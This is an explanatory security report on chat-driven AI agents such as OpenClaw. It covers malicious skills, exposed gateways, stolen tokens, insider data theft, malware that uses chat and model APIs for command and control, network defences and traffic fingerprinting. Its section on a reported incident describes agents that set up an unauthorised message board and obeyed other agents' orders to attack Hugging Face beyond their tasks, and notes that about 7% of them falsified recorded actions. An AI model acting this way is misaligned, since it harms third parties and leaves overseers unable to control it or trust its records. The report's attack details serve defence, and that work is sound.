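A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that teaches an agent a new task. Owners download skills from public registries such as ClawHub, and the agent treats the instructions as legitimate. An owner who wrongly trusts a skill's author therefore lets that author give the agent orders. Skills in OpenClaw could also write directly to the agent's lasting memory, according to MITRE, so a bad skill could keep affecting the agent after it was used.

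In MITRE's case of 26 January, researchers exploited flaws in the registry's API to make their skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. The flaws may have inflated that number, so it is not a count of affected people. The case still shows that a skill's popularity is a poor test of its safety.

Criminals have used this route. McCauley and colleagues reported skills on ClawHub that told OpenClaw to download Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords and other data from Apple computers. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a further set that included two information stealers for macOS. The evidence of real attacks is therefore better here than for prompt injection through documents. In the Atomic Stealer case, though, the skill contained a single order for the agent, to download the malware. The malware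 then collected the data itself, so the criminals did not need to keep commanding the agent.

OpenClaw's maintainers responded by having VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, scan the skills on ClawHub. The scan doesn't cover malware hosted elsewhere. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Steals OpenClaw AI Agent Configuration Files and Gateway Tokens* (2026) describes a campaign in which the skill was only a decoy and the malware was on a lookalike website.

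Narrow permissions limit the damage when a scan misses something. *The OpenClaw Security Saga*, by the data-security company Cyera, reports that of 1,937 skills analysed from ClawHub, 336 (about 17%) asked for access to Google Workspace and 170 for access to Microsoft 365, often with permission to change data as well as read it. Many of these requests may be reasonable, since a calendar assistant needs write access to book a meeting. Somebody has to judge whether the task needs each permission, and the agent then reuses the access without asking again.

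### Exposed control interfaces and stolen tokens

The gateway's control interface accepts anyone who presents the right credential, or in some cases anyone who appears to be on the same computer. An outsider who gets in does not need to trick the model, because the gateway treats their instructions as the owner's.

Estimates of how many gateways are reachable from the public internet vary widely. McCauley and colleagues found more than 17,000 in early February 2026, Flare puts the number above 30,000, and The Hacker News cites a SecurityScorecard analysis that found hundreds of thousands. These counts don't show how many gateways are open to anyone, because a gateway normally requires authentication. However, an earlier flaw let some outside traffic pass as local and skip that check.

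Keeping the gateway on the loopback address removes that exposure but makes the control page harder to reach remotely. It did not protect against ClawJacked, a flaw that Oasis Security found in February. If a developer with a running gateway visited a malicious website, a script on the page could connect to the gateway through the developer's browser. The gateway did not limit password guesses from the same computer, and it approved new local devices automatically. The attacker then had complete control of the agent. OpenClaw released a fix within 24 hours of Oasis's report, according to The Hacker News.

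The quick fix for the one-click attack of 1 February protects only the people who install it. McCauley and colleagues identified the versions that exposed servers were running and estimated that about a third were older than the patch. MITRE notes that an adversary who got in through this attack could change the configuration so that the agent stopped asking for confirmation. Requiring human approval is therefore a weak defence if whoever reaches the control interface can turn the requirement off.

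Ordinary malware can also steal tokens. In a real infection described by The Hacker News, an information stealer took a victim's gateway token, the keys for pairing devices and the file that set out the agent's principles. Hudson Rock, which found the case, said the malware had no special module for OpenClaw and had picked up the files in a broad search for sensitive data. The thief could have used the token to connect to the gateway if its port was exposed, but there is no report that anyone went on to command the agent.

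The type of token stolen matters to an investigator because a gateway token can let the thief give orders as the owner, whereas a bot token only lets the thief pose as the agent. After an infection, the owner should replace both tokens and then reconnect the chat services and paired devices, which takes some time.

### An employee who uses the agent as designed

With an insider, the sender check and the file permissions can all work correctly. The trust that fails is the employer's.

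DTEX, which sells software that monitors staff computers for insider risk, describes how this could happen in *Detecting Agentic AI on Endpoints Before Data Exfiltration*. In its scenario, an employee installs an agent on a work computer and instructs it through a personal messaging account. With NanoClaw, which keeps its agents in containers, the employee first makes a sensitive folder available inside the container. The agent can then read the files and send them out through the messaging service, bypassing the usual tools that look for data leaving the company. DTEX simulated this in its own test environments, which it calls "not exhaustive", and does not claim to have observed a theft of this kind.

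Theft by an insider is still a plausible use of the software, because each step uses a normal feature. Two defences that help against outsiders work less well here. A container protects the computer from a misled agent, but the insider decides what goes into the container. Requiring human approval has no effect if the insider is the person who gives it.

DTEX recommends that employers identify their most sensitive data, test what an agent can reach, and limit access to what each job requires. Limits on the employee's own account are the most dependable of these measures, since an agent running under that account inherits them whatever chat service it uses. These limits also slow down honest staff who need an unusual file. DTEX also advises employers to monitor the prompts people give their agents and what the agents do. This monitoring can help establish intent, but it means reading employees'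 messages, some of which may be personal. DTEX reports no figures for how much theft any of these steps prevents.

### Agents that take orders from other agents

In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI gave one another orders, although each was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Around 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

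The agents had improvised the board in a package repository, a service from which programs download software components. In Lampson's terms, it was closest to a storage channel. The incident shows how readily an agent may accept an order from another agent. It is not evidence that attackers command agents through Telegram or Slack, because the board was not a chat application.

One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents acted as recruiters and pressed others to run experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. No person had given the coordinator or the recruiters authority over other agents.

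OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that followed another agent's order against its own judgement. The agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was outside its task, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the second had no more right to permit the action than the first. OpenAI concluded that its agents "did not consistently distrust goals passed along by other agents". Some agents refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing.

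These agents were working under reduced safeguards, many of them on impossible tasks, and an internal research model drove most of the activity. The share that joined in therefore can't be used to estimate how likely someone's invoice assistant is to do the same. The narrower lesson is that a chat-driven agent that accepts another agent as a permitted sender may carry out an order that no person gave.

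The investigators also found that about 7% of the agents whose records they examined had falsified some of the recorded actions. The falsifications they saw were small tests, but someone tracing an order back through several agents may still need records that the agents could not alter.

In an evaluation OpenAI built after the incident, running a model with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The evaluation did not measure whether agents obeyed each other less or whether they resisted injected text. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but it made that estimate after improving its monitors with what it had learned from the incident.

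OpenAI is building training environments to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, but has not yet published results from them. A model trained this way would have to refuse such instructions while still accepting work that its owner had delegated through another agent. OpenAI says its wider response, which included stricter isolation and a pause in some training, came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

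## Why chat services are hard to block

Blocking a chat service is the simplest way to stop anyone from commanding an agent through it, but staff and customers rely on the same services. Defenders have faced this choice for years with ordinary malware, some of which receives commands through chat. An agent that uses a remote model also needs a connection to the model's provider, and attackers have used that kind of traffic as cover too.

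### HEAVYGRAM and its Telegram bots

In March 2026 the FBI warned that hackers working for Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security were controlling malware through Telegram. In September it published a more detailed analysis of seven samples of the malware, which it calls HEAVYGRAM. According to the FBI's *Update on Government of Iran Cyber Actors’ Deployment of Telegram C2*, the hackers have used the malware since autumn 2023 against Iranian dissidents, journalists opposed to Iran and members of opposition groups around the world. They contacted their targets on Telegram, WhatsApp or Instagram, offered technical help, and persuaded them to install remote-support software or a fake copy of a familiar program.

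HSToday's *Iranian Cyber Actors Using Telegram for Malware Delivery, FBI FLASH Warns* reports that the FBI assessed that this malware supplied some of the material the online group Handala Hack claimed to have stolen and posted.

HEAVYGRAM is a conventional program with built-in commands, not an AI agent. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tracks it as CHOSEN BRICK, according to The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Handala Hack Tied to HEAVYGRAM Telegram Backdoor That Can Steal Passwords* (2026). *Iranian Cyber Targeting of Dissidents, Activists and Journalists* (2026), a joint advisory from the NCSC, the FBI and Dutch intelligence, reports that an operator can use the Telegram bot to take screenshots, switch on the microphone, copy Telegram and WhatsApp data from the browser, and wipe the computer. The malware restarts whenever the victim logs in.

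An OpenClaw gateway with a Telegram bot looks much the same on the network as malware controlled through Telegram, because both connect to the address that Telegram provides for bots. The NCSC advises organisations to check their logs for connections to that address and investigate any they would not expect in normal business. This is a good test in an office where nobody runs a bot. But it would also pick up an employee's chat-driven agent, and the log entry alone would not show whether the defender had found the agent or malware.

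The NCSC found that each infected device connects to its own Telegram bot, so a defender who identifies one bot can't use it to find or block the others. It also found that recent versions of the malware connect through proxies, which are intermediate servers, to obscure the use of Telegram. According to the NCSC, the hackers often approach a target on a work device, and if that fails or looks too risky, they ask the person to open the file on a personal device, where a block on the company's network has no effect.

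The FBI advises people to install updates, download software only from trusted sources, run antivirus software, use strong passwords with a second login step, and report suspicious messages. It also urges organisations to search for technical traces of the seven samples. The NCSC considers training people to recognise such approaches the best defence. Most of this advice aims to prevent infection, which is easier than telling HEAVYGRAM's messages apart from everyone else's once it is running.

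### How much malware uses chat

Other attackers have used Telegram bots to control malware inside government institutions in the Middle East, according to *Telegram Bot API exploited in multi-stage cyberattack against government institutions*, a notice on Azerbaijan's government computer-emergency site. The attackers probably operated from East Asia.

MITRE's catalogue files such cases under two-way communication through a legitimate web service. The entry, *Web Service* (2020, last updated in May 2026), lists more than 50 groups, campaigns and malicious programs. Most used cloud storage, blogs or code-hosting sites. Two used Telegram's bot interface, and two others used the older messaging systems AOL Instant Messenger and Jabber. The list collects known examples, so it can't show how common each method is.

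The best available figures on how much malware uses messaging applications come from a study of more than 400 malware families by Recorded Future (2023), a threat-intelligence company. Digital Watch's *Hackers abuse legitimate internet services to blur malicious activities* reports that at least a quarter of these families, all active in the previous two years, used legitimate internet services. Thirty families, less than 8% of the total, used messaging applications. Telegram accounted for 66.7% of the messaging cases and Discord for 27.8%.

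These percentages are consistent with a small sample of 36 cases, 24 involving Telegram and 10 involving Discord. Programs that steal passwords and other data made up 87.5% of the Telegram cases and 80% of the Discord cases. Such a program may use Telegram only to send out stolen data, not to receive commands. The study counted malware families rather than infections, so a program found on ten computers counted as much as one found on a million. Recorded Future expected the abuse to increase but found too little comparable reporting to establish a trend.

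A second study, *Hiding in Plain Sight* by Yao, Fuller and colleagues, used automated analysis on 10,000 individual malware samples and found that 893, about 9%, used web applications in place of the attacker's own server. That figure includes every kind of web application, so the share for chat can't be higher. Both studies date from 2023, before the current chat-driven agents existed. They suggest that control through chat was an established but minority method in malware.

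Datadog's *From IRC to Instant Messaging* (2024) traces the use of chat services to control malware back to IRC, an early group-chat system. Datadog considers the shift to Discord and Telegram hard to counter because many businesses need chat platforms. In CyberScoop's *Hackers are increasingly hiding within services such as Slack and Trello*, Recorded Future's researchers say that Telegram and Discord are free, easy to program and widely used by both victims and criminals, "and thus hard to block".

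A company that doesn't need Telegram can block it without losing anything. A service becomes more useful to an intruder the more a company depends on it, because it is harder to block. Recorded Future (2026) therefore advises defenders to decide whether to block, flag or allow each high-risk service based on how critical it is and how much risk the organisation accepts.

### The agent's second connection

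A defender could instead block the model provider, since most agents can't work without a model. One rule would stop every agent that uses that provider, whichever chat service carried the instructions, but it may also disrupt approved work by staff and other software that depends on the provider. Attackers have noticed that traffic to model providers is becoming ordinary.

Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes malware that the company's incident responders found in July 2025 at an organisation where intruders had been present for months. The malware communicated with the attackers through OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building custom assistants. The attackers left encrypted commands as messages in an OpenAI account. The malware collected and decrypted the commands, ran them on the victim's computer, and posted the encrypted results to the same account.

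Microsoft found that the malware used OpenAI's service only to store and return messages, and that the attackers exploited no flaw in it. No language model was involved. Until OpenAI disabled the account and key that the malware used, a network operator would have seen encrypted connections to OpenAI, much like those of any program that uses its models. Microsoft suggests listing which programs connect to OpenAI's address, from how many devices and on how many days. An unfamiliar program on that list deserves attention even though the destination is legitimate.

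Akamai, a security and content-delivery company, found malware that imitated requests to an AI model but connected instead to the attackers' own server, a small program running on Tencent's cloud. The server's web address ended in the path that OpenAI uses for chat requests and that many other providers have adopted. Akamai believes the attackers chose this path to look legitimate to network administrators.

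The malware imitated these requests poorly. A genuine request normally includes a key, the name of a model and a list of messages, but the malware sent only a block of encoded text. Akamai compared this with traffic to 151 endpoints of the same type among its customers and found that all of them followed the usual format with small variations. Akamai concedes that the attackers could in theory have had a model behind their server, but considers the path a disguise.

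According to MITRE, a third program, LAMEHUG, did use a model hosted by Hugging Face to write Windows commands, then ran them and sent the files it collected to the attackers' servers.

| Malware | What it contacted | Did a model take part? | Effect of blocking OpenAI's address |
|---|---|---|---|
| SesameOp | OpenAI, through the attackers' account | No | Cuts the command channel |
| The malware Akamai found | The attackers' own server on Tencent's cloud | No sign of one | None |
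| LAMEHUG | Hugging Face, plus the attackers' servers | Yes, it wrote the commands | None |

Blocking one AI company would have stopped one of the three. Akamai recommends that organisations learn which AI services their software should use and flag similar requests that go anywhere else. This would probably produce some false alarms, because a company's own model server may use the same path at an unrecorded address.

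### Blocking a domain or an address

A firewall can block connections to a chat service's IP addresses, and a company's DNS server, which translates names into addresses, can refuse to look up the service's name. Either measure can cut off a gateway on that network, because the gateway has to open the connection itself. The block has to cover the agent's computer, but it can work even if the owner's phone can still reach Telegram.

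Blocking a chat service entirely also stops people on the network from using it for legitimate conversations. On Telegram, a company can block most bots without affecting its staff's conversations, because most bots use the dedicated address on the NCSC's list, while the apps that people use connect to other addresses. However, this would also block any bot the company runs for customers or automatic alerts. The same approach doesn't work for OpenClaw on WhatsApp, because OpenClaw connects as a linked device, as a person's desktop client does.

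The sender can get around any such block by moving to another service. Hermes supports about twenty, so an employee who finds Telegram blocked can connect the agent to something else. Malware can switch automatically. MITRE lists CozyCar, which kept Twitter accounts as a backup channel, and Comnie, which used several public sites so that DNS blocking would not cut it off. Blocking by IP address is also unreliable, because unrelated websites often share an address and a service may change its own.

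An office firewall also can't block traffic from a laptop at home, or from one in the office that connects through a personal phone. A company can require its laptops to send all traffic through its own network wherever they are, but this can slow them down and doesn't cover computers the company doesn't manage.

### Filtering by server name

Filtering by name solves the problem of shared addresses. Where the opening message of a TLS connection still shows the server's name, the firewall can read it and drop connections to listed services without affecting other sites at the same address. The filter does not decrypt anything, so it cannot distinguish a customer's question from an order to an agent. Like an address block, it can also be evaded by using a proxy, another network or a different chat service.

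Encrypted Client Hello, the 2026 standard for encrypting that opening message, can hide the name from the filter. The server's operator publishes an encryption key, usually through DNS. The program then sends a readable outer message with the real opening message encrypted inside it. The outer message contains only a general name, such as the name of the delivery network hosting the site. A firewall that blocks the general name will also block every other site that uses it.

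The standard takes effect only if both the program and the server support it, and an agent's gateway may not support it even if browsers do. If a company's computers use its DNS server, the company can still see which names they look up and can withhold the published key, in which case the program normally sends the name in readable form. Administrators can also switch the feature off in some browsers. Both measures reduce privacy on unrelated sites to keep the filter working, and neither affects a personal laptop with its own DNS settings.

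### Decrypting TLS at a company proxy

To see more than the server's name, a company has to decrypt the traffic, which is called TLS inspection. It first sets up its computers to trust certificates it issues itself. When a program tries to contact Telegram, the company's proxy answers in Telegram's place with one of these certificates. The proxy decrypts the data, checks it, and passes it to the real server over a second TLS connection.

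The proxy can read the instructions sent to a Telegram bot, the bot's replies and its identity. The bot's secret token is part of the web address in each request, so a proxy that logs full addresses also records working credentials. The company then has to protect that log as carefully as it protects passwords.

A company proxy that decrypts TLS traffic still can't read WhatsApp or Signal messages, because they remain end-to-end encrypted. Some messaging apps also reject the company's certificate and stop working until an administrator exempts them from inspection.

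Defenders can sometimes get around this by inspecting the agent's connection to its model, because the gateway forwards the decrypted text over ordinary TLS. A proxy that inspects this connection can read the instruction and any file contents the agent sends to the model. This does not work if the model runs on the same computer.

Inspection would also have helped in Akamai's case, where the missing parts of the request were the main clue. It would have helped less with SesameOp, which encrypted its commands and results before sending them. An analyst checking the traffic at the proxy would have seen genuine requests to OpenAI with unreadable contents. Those might look odd, but legitimate programs also send encoded data.

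TLS inspection is the most intrusive of these measures. The proxy can expose employees' banking and medical correspondence unless the company exempts the sites involved, and an intruder who takes over the proxy can read everything that passes through it. A personal phone normally rejects the company's certificate, so the company can block the phone's traffic on the office network but not read it.

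### Permitting only approved workspaces or bots

Each organisation on Slack has its own workspace, and a company may need access to only some of them. Slack can refuse sign-ins to workspaces the company has not approved. For this to work, the company's proxy has to decrypt requests to Slack and add the list of approved workspaces. Within an approved workspace, administrators can also require people to get permission before installing an app, including an agent's bot.

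These limits can stop an employee from controlling a work computer through a private workspace while colleagues keep using the official one. They are a nuisance for contractors and consultants, who may belong to several clients' workspaces. Administrators should test whether the workspace limit applies to a program with a bot token, since a bot does not sign in the way a person does.

Telegram has no workspaces, but a proxy that decrypts its traffic can allow the company's own bot and block all others. This would work better against HEAVYGRAM than a list of known malicious bots, because the list would not include the bot the hackers create for their next victim. A bot that reaches Telegram through an outside proxy could still escape the rule unless the company also blocks that route.

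An approved workspace can still be unsafe, because an outsider can use a colleague's stolen account and a shared document can contain a prompt injection. Restricting Slack to approved workspaces would also have had no effect on the Telegram bot that the agent added in Zenity's demonstration.

### Allowing only the destinations an agent needs

The company can instead block all outgoing connections from the agent's computer except those the agent needs for its work. A typical list of permitted connections might include one chat service, one model provider, the company's file server and the sources of software updates. MITRE recommends the same principle for web services in general, using a proxy to block unauthorised ones.

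With such a list, called a destination allowlist, the defender doesn't have to know the attacker's address in advance. The list would have stopped the malware that Akamai found from reaching its server on Tencent's cloud, and the agent in HiddenLayer's demonstration from checking the researchers' web server for tasks. An agent on Slack could not have connected to Zenity's Telegram bot, because Telegram would not have been on the list.

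A list of permitted services can't distinguish between two accounts at the same service. SesameOp would have worked on a computer that was allowed to contact OpenAI, since the attackers used their own OpenAI account. If Telegram is on the list, a stranger's bot is as reachable as the owner's.

The main drawback is that the agent can no longer browse freely. A request to compare prices from five new suppliers will fail until someone allows the suppliers' websites. NemoClaw restores some flexibility by letting the owner approve blocked connections one at a time, but this requires a person to be available.

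The rules should be on a firewall outside the computer if possible, because an agent or intruder with administrator rights could change rules stored on the computer. This is easy to arrange for a desktop that stays in the office, but a laptop loses the protection when its owner takes it home, unless the company forces the laptop's traffic back through the office.

### An office that needs Telegram

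Suppose a small travel company has 25 computers. Staff use 24 of them to answer customers in the ordinary Telegram app. The last one is a desktop running an agent that uses a remote model to update bookings on the company's file server. The manager gives the agent instructions through Slack, and worries that text planted in a customer's e-mail could make it connect to a stranger's Telegram bot.

The company could block Telegram on the whole office network, or it could let the agent's computer connect only to Slack, the model provider, the mail and file servers, and software update servers.

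| What happens | Telegram blocked for the whole office | Destination list for the agent's computer |
|---|---|---|
| A customer writes on Telegram | Staff can't answer from the office network | Staff answer as usual |
| The manager instructs the agent through Slack | Works | Works |
| Planted text tells the agent to contact a stranger's Telegram bot | The connection fails | The connection fails |
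| Planted text tells the agent to take orders from an unknown web server | The connection succeeds | The connection fails |
| The manager asks the agent to check a new hotel's website | Works | Fails until someone adds the site |
| HEAVYGRAM infects one of the other 24 computers | A direct connection to Telegram fails | The connection succeeds |
| An employee runs another agent on a personal laptop through a phone | No effect | No effect |

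The office-wide block cuts off Telegram on 24 other computers, yet the agent can still receive commands from a web server. The destination list protects the agent's computer better, and the company loses only some of the agent's web research. The list doesn't protect the other 24 computers, but the company could partly protect them by blocking Telegram's bot address across the office. Staff could still use the app, and HEAVYGRAM would lose its direct connection, though it might still connect through a proxy.

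If the manager wanted to instruct the agent through Telegram, the company would have to add Telegram to the list of permitted addresses, and the agent could then reach a stranger's bot too. To prevent this, the company could decrypt that one computer's traffic and permit only the manager's bot, which is far less intrusive than inspecting all 25 computers. Keeping the agent on Slack avoids the decryption, but planted text could still direct the agent to a stranger's Slack workspace through the same permitted address.

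## What encrypted traffic reveals about an agent

A company that allows Telegram or Slack can still study the metadata of the encrypted traffic on its network. Traffic fingerprinting infers which program or activity produced the packets from patterns in their size, direction and timing.

Most researchers in this field study traffic analysis as a threat to privacy, where an eavesdropper on a café's Wi-Fi or at an internet provider wants to know what someone is asking an AI. A company's security team could apply the same methods to its own network to look for agents it did not approve or agents that someone else has taken over. The methods work well in laboratory tests, but those tests leave out the chat connection that carries the agent's orders.

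### From packets to features

Researchers represent traffic as a trace, which is a list of packets in order of time. For each packet, the trace holds the time t since the first packet, a direction d (1 for outgoing, −1 for incoming) and a size s in bytes:

T = (t₁, d₁, s₁), (t₂, d₂, s₂), …, (tₙ, dₙ, sₙ)

An invented trace of six packets might look like this:

| Time (seconds) | Direction | Size (bytes) |
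|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | Outgoing | 900 |
| 0.02 | Outgoing | 1,400 |
| 1.10 | Incoming | 120 |
| 1.14 | Incoming | 130 |
| 1.19 | Incoming | 110 |
| 3.50 | Outgoing | 1,400 |

The first two packets travel in the same direction, so they form a burst of 2,300 bytes. After 1.08 seconds, three small packets come back in a burst of 360 bytes. After another 2.31 seconds, the computer sends 1,400 more bytes. This could be one turn of an agent's loop, in which the computer sends a request to the model, receives a tool call and sends back the tool's result. Six packets aren't enough to confirm this, because many other programs also send a request, wait and send another.

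Packet sizes reflect the length of the encrypted data because TLS usually adds only a small, constant amount to it. A language model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. In that case, packet sizes vary with token length, and the pauses between packets depend on how fast the model generates tokens.

A classifier is a program that assigns each trace to a category, such as "agent A" or "agent B". It usually needs the same number of inputs, or features, for every trace, whatever its length. Researchers can summarise the trace in a fixed set of statistics, such as the number of bursts, their median size and the longest pause. They can also cut it into time slices and count the packets and bytes in each direction within each slice. With one-second slices, the example has two outgoing packets in the first slice,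 three incoming packets in the second, nothing in the third and one outgoing packet in the fourth.

Researchers train a classifier on traces whose source they know, then test it on traces they held back. If the same question appears in both sets, the classifier may recognise the question instead of the agent, so careful researchers put all repetitions of a question in the same set.

In a closed-world test, every trace comes from a category in the classifier's training data. An open-world test also includes traces from other categories, which the classifier must label as unknown. An office network is an open world because most of its traffic comes from programs outside the training data.

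In the results below, recall is the share of real cases that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all categories. Balanced accuracy is the average recall across categories.

### Recognising the agent

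In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tried to identify 50 of the most popular GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users build and share, from their encrypted traffic. They prepared 150 prompts for each one, designed to trigger its special functions. A program entered the prompts on ChatGPT's website through a browser while the researchers recorded the traffic.

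The AgentPrint system divides each trace into 1,800 time slices and counts the packets and bytes sent in each direction during each slice, which gives 7,200 numbers per trace. A convolutional neural network, a type of classifier suited to finding local patterns, then identifies the agent from these numbers.

| Traffic available to the observer | Closed world (macro F1) | Open world (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|
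| Only the connection to ChatGPT | 0.824 | 0.812 |
| All the traffic from the interaction | 0.866 | 0.848 |

These results are strong for a choice among 50 agents. The results in the second row are better largely because some agents sent the browser to distinctive outside websites. Agents that mostly produced plain text were harder to tell apart.

The open-world result is less reassuring than it looks because only about 6% of the traces in the dataset came from unfamiliar agents. The dataset had 7,311 traces from the 50 agents on the list and 428 from 166 others. On a real network the proportions would probably be reversed, so the classifier could misidentify far more unfamiliar agents as ones on its list.

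Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise five kinds of behaviour: calling an outside service, analysing a document, generating an image, sending the user to a link, and answering in plain text. The main text reports a macro F1 of 0.924, but the appendix reports 0.889 for what appears to be the same experiment. Either score shows that these activities leave different patterns in the traffic. For example, an image request produced some text, then a wait, then a large burst of data, while traffic from a text conversation was fairly uniform.

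Several conditions made the task easier than it would be in an office. The researchers assumed that the user talked to one agent at a time, that the observer could tell when the conversation began, and that other browsing did not interfere. They also discarded plain-text conversations with fewer than 500 characters, which would exclude short exchanges such as a chat-driven agent answering "The total is £4,310."

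ChatGPT runs its tools on OpenAI's servers, so an observer sees only the traffic between those servers and the browser. An OpenClaw agent runs its tools on the owner's computer and may fetch web pages from there, so a network operator can see more. AgentPrint's training data contains no such traffic, so its scores can't be applied to self-hosted agents.

### Recognising the model and the task

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026) is a larger benchmark that covers the model behind a service, the kind of question a user asks, and the work of several agents together. The team sent each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of 10 models, for 60,000 interactions. They summarised each trace in 168 features and classified the traces with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

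The classifier identified the model with a balanced accuracy of 97.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. In a smaller experiment, burst features alone gave 94.2%, compared with 95.7% for all the features together and only 30.2% for total volume and direction. Total volume depends heavily on the question, while bursts depend more on how the server divides up its answer.

The traffic fingerprint depends on the whole service, including the model. Two models built on the same base were easy to tell apart because further training had changed how one of them answered. A provider might also change its fingerprint by updating its server software, and a defender would then have to collect new training data.

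Pouryousef and colleagues report in their abstract a mean accuracy of 76.7% for identifying the type of prompt, such as code generation or mathematical reasoning. Their detailed tables show 65.1% using all the traffic and 67.4% using only the model's responses, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Using only the length of the request gave 51.7%, since some types of prompt were much longer than others. Request length would be unreliable in practice because people can ask for the same thing in ten words or a hundred.

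The researchers also recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, including fixing bugs and analysing contracts. The abstract reports up to 90.7% accuracy in identifying the task, but the detailed results show about 85% and 86% for two ways of organising the team. The number of runs also differs, with 2,838 in the abstract and 3,970 in the body. These figures are best read as approximate, but all the accuracies are far above the 10% expected from guessing.

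The classifier's accuracy was 83% when it was trained and tested on teams with the same structure, but 52% when the structure differed. With traffic from only one agent, accuracy was 66.5% or 78%, depending on the team's structure. A defender who sees only one agent's traffic might therefore still learn something about the team's task, provided the training data covers similar teams.

All these tests were closed-world, and the researchers assumed that the observer could separate one interaction from the next. Although the title refers to cloud services, they ran the models on their own hardware, so the traffic avoided delays from other customers' requests and busy internet connections, which could blur the timing. Even in this setting, rewording the prompts reduced accuracy in identifying the model from 93.2% to 69.5%.

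Such a classifier could still help a company tell which model an agent is using through an aggregator. Canale and Soulis describe aggregators as services that resell hundreds of models through a single address, so the address does not identify the model. The pattern of bursts might, but nobody has shown that this works through an aggregator, whose servers may divide up the answers differently.

### Recognising the subject of a conversation

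In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could pick out conversations about one sensitive subject, the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of a question about it and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted responses.

For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that averages precision over different levels of recall. Every model leaked some information, but those from Google and Amazon leaked less, with scores between about 71% and 84%. The test used only single exchanges about one subject, so it doesn't measure how well an observer could follow a long conversation on any topic.

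The researchers then estimated how well a classifier would work if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. They projected that for 17 models, it could find 5–20% of these conversations with 100% precision. They calculated this from the ordinary test results and advise reading it conservatively, because they did not observe traffic with so few target conversations.

That caution is warranted because, for several models, projected precision drops from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier has to find half of the target conversations instead of a fifth. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated test questions would produce that drop. The projected 100% therefore probably means that no false alarm occurred in a test of roughly this size. Such a test is too small to establish how many would occur in hundreds of thousands of conversations.

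In response to the research, OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, according to McDonald and Bar Or. OpenAI and Microsoft now add a random amount of meaningless text to each piece of a streamed answer, so packet sizes no longer match word lengths closely. Some other providers declined to act or did not reply. All the main results date from before these fixes.

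In a test on one model hosted by Microsoft, padding only reduced the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, because timing and total size still revealed some information. McDonald and Bar Or nevertheless think padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques. Providers can also send several tokens together or add dummy packets. Dummy packets hide more of the timing but can double or triple the traffic.

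Padding that protects users also removes evidence that defenders could use. A security team that had trained a classifier on unpadded OpenAI traffic would have to retrain it and might get worse results. The padding applies to the answers, so the team can still see which computers contacted the provider, when, and roughly how much they uploaded.

The trade-off still seems worthwhile, because a company can examine its own computers or ask for an agent's logs, while an eavesdropper in a café has only the traffic. The privacy risk also extends beyond single conversations. Zhang and colleagues asked 49 people which agents they would use at work, simulated the errors an observer would make in identifying those agents, and estimated each person's type of job from the results. The correct type was among the first three guesses 69.1% of the time. A security team that fingerprints staff traffic collects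 similar information about its colleagues, even if it only wants to find agents.

### Telling harmful work from ordinary work

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published test of what a defender needs, in *ANT*. They recorded 3,114 runs by agents with locally running tools, including Claude Code connected to a DeepSeek model. Most tasks were ordinary, such as answering questions or writing software. In 416 runs, the agents carried out cyberattack tasks in isolated environments, such as attacking a deliberately flawed practice website.

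The researchers applied 13 existing traffic-analysis methods. They hid the network addresses, so the methods had to rely on sizes, directions and timing. All 13 classified more than 90% of the test runs correctly, yet seven found fewer than half of the malicious runs.

Of the 209 test runs, 189 were harmless, so a detector that never raised an alert would have been right 90.4% of the time. Deep Fingerprinting, a method originally developed to recognise websites, found 17 of the 20 malicious runs and raised two false alarms. Because the test included only 20 malicious runs, detecting one more or one fewer would have changed its recall by five percentage points.

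Many methods missed malicious runs because the work resembled ordinary work. An agent writing attack code and one writing a billing program both send text to a model, wait, receive code and perhaps run it, and encryption hides the content that would distinguish them.

The test also applies the label "malicious" to a task regardless of who ordered it. In Zenity's demonstration, the outsider had the agent list files and send some of them elsewhere, which an owner might also request. Even a classifier that identified every task correctly would not show whether the owner or a stranger had requested it.

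Li and colleagues had more success with individual steps, at least the common and distinctive ones. When Claude Code fetched a web page, the traffic included a lookup of the site's name and a download. When it searched the web, most of the traffic went to the model's provider, which carried out the search. An investigator could use such patterns to estimate when an agent opened an outside page that might have contained a prompt injection. The researchers labeled the steps by matching their recordings to the agents' session logs. An investigator with access to those logs would normally start with them.

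### The chat connection

None of these studies recorded an agent that received its instructions through a chat service. Zhang and colleagues observed a browser connected to ChatGPT. Pouryousef and colleagues observed connections to models, as did McDonald and Bar Or. Li and colleagues recorded all of an agent's traffic, but a program on the same computer gave the agent its task directly.

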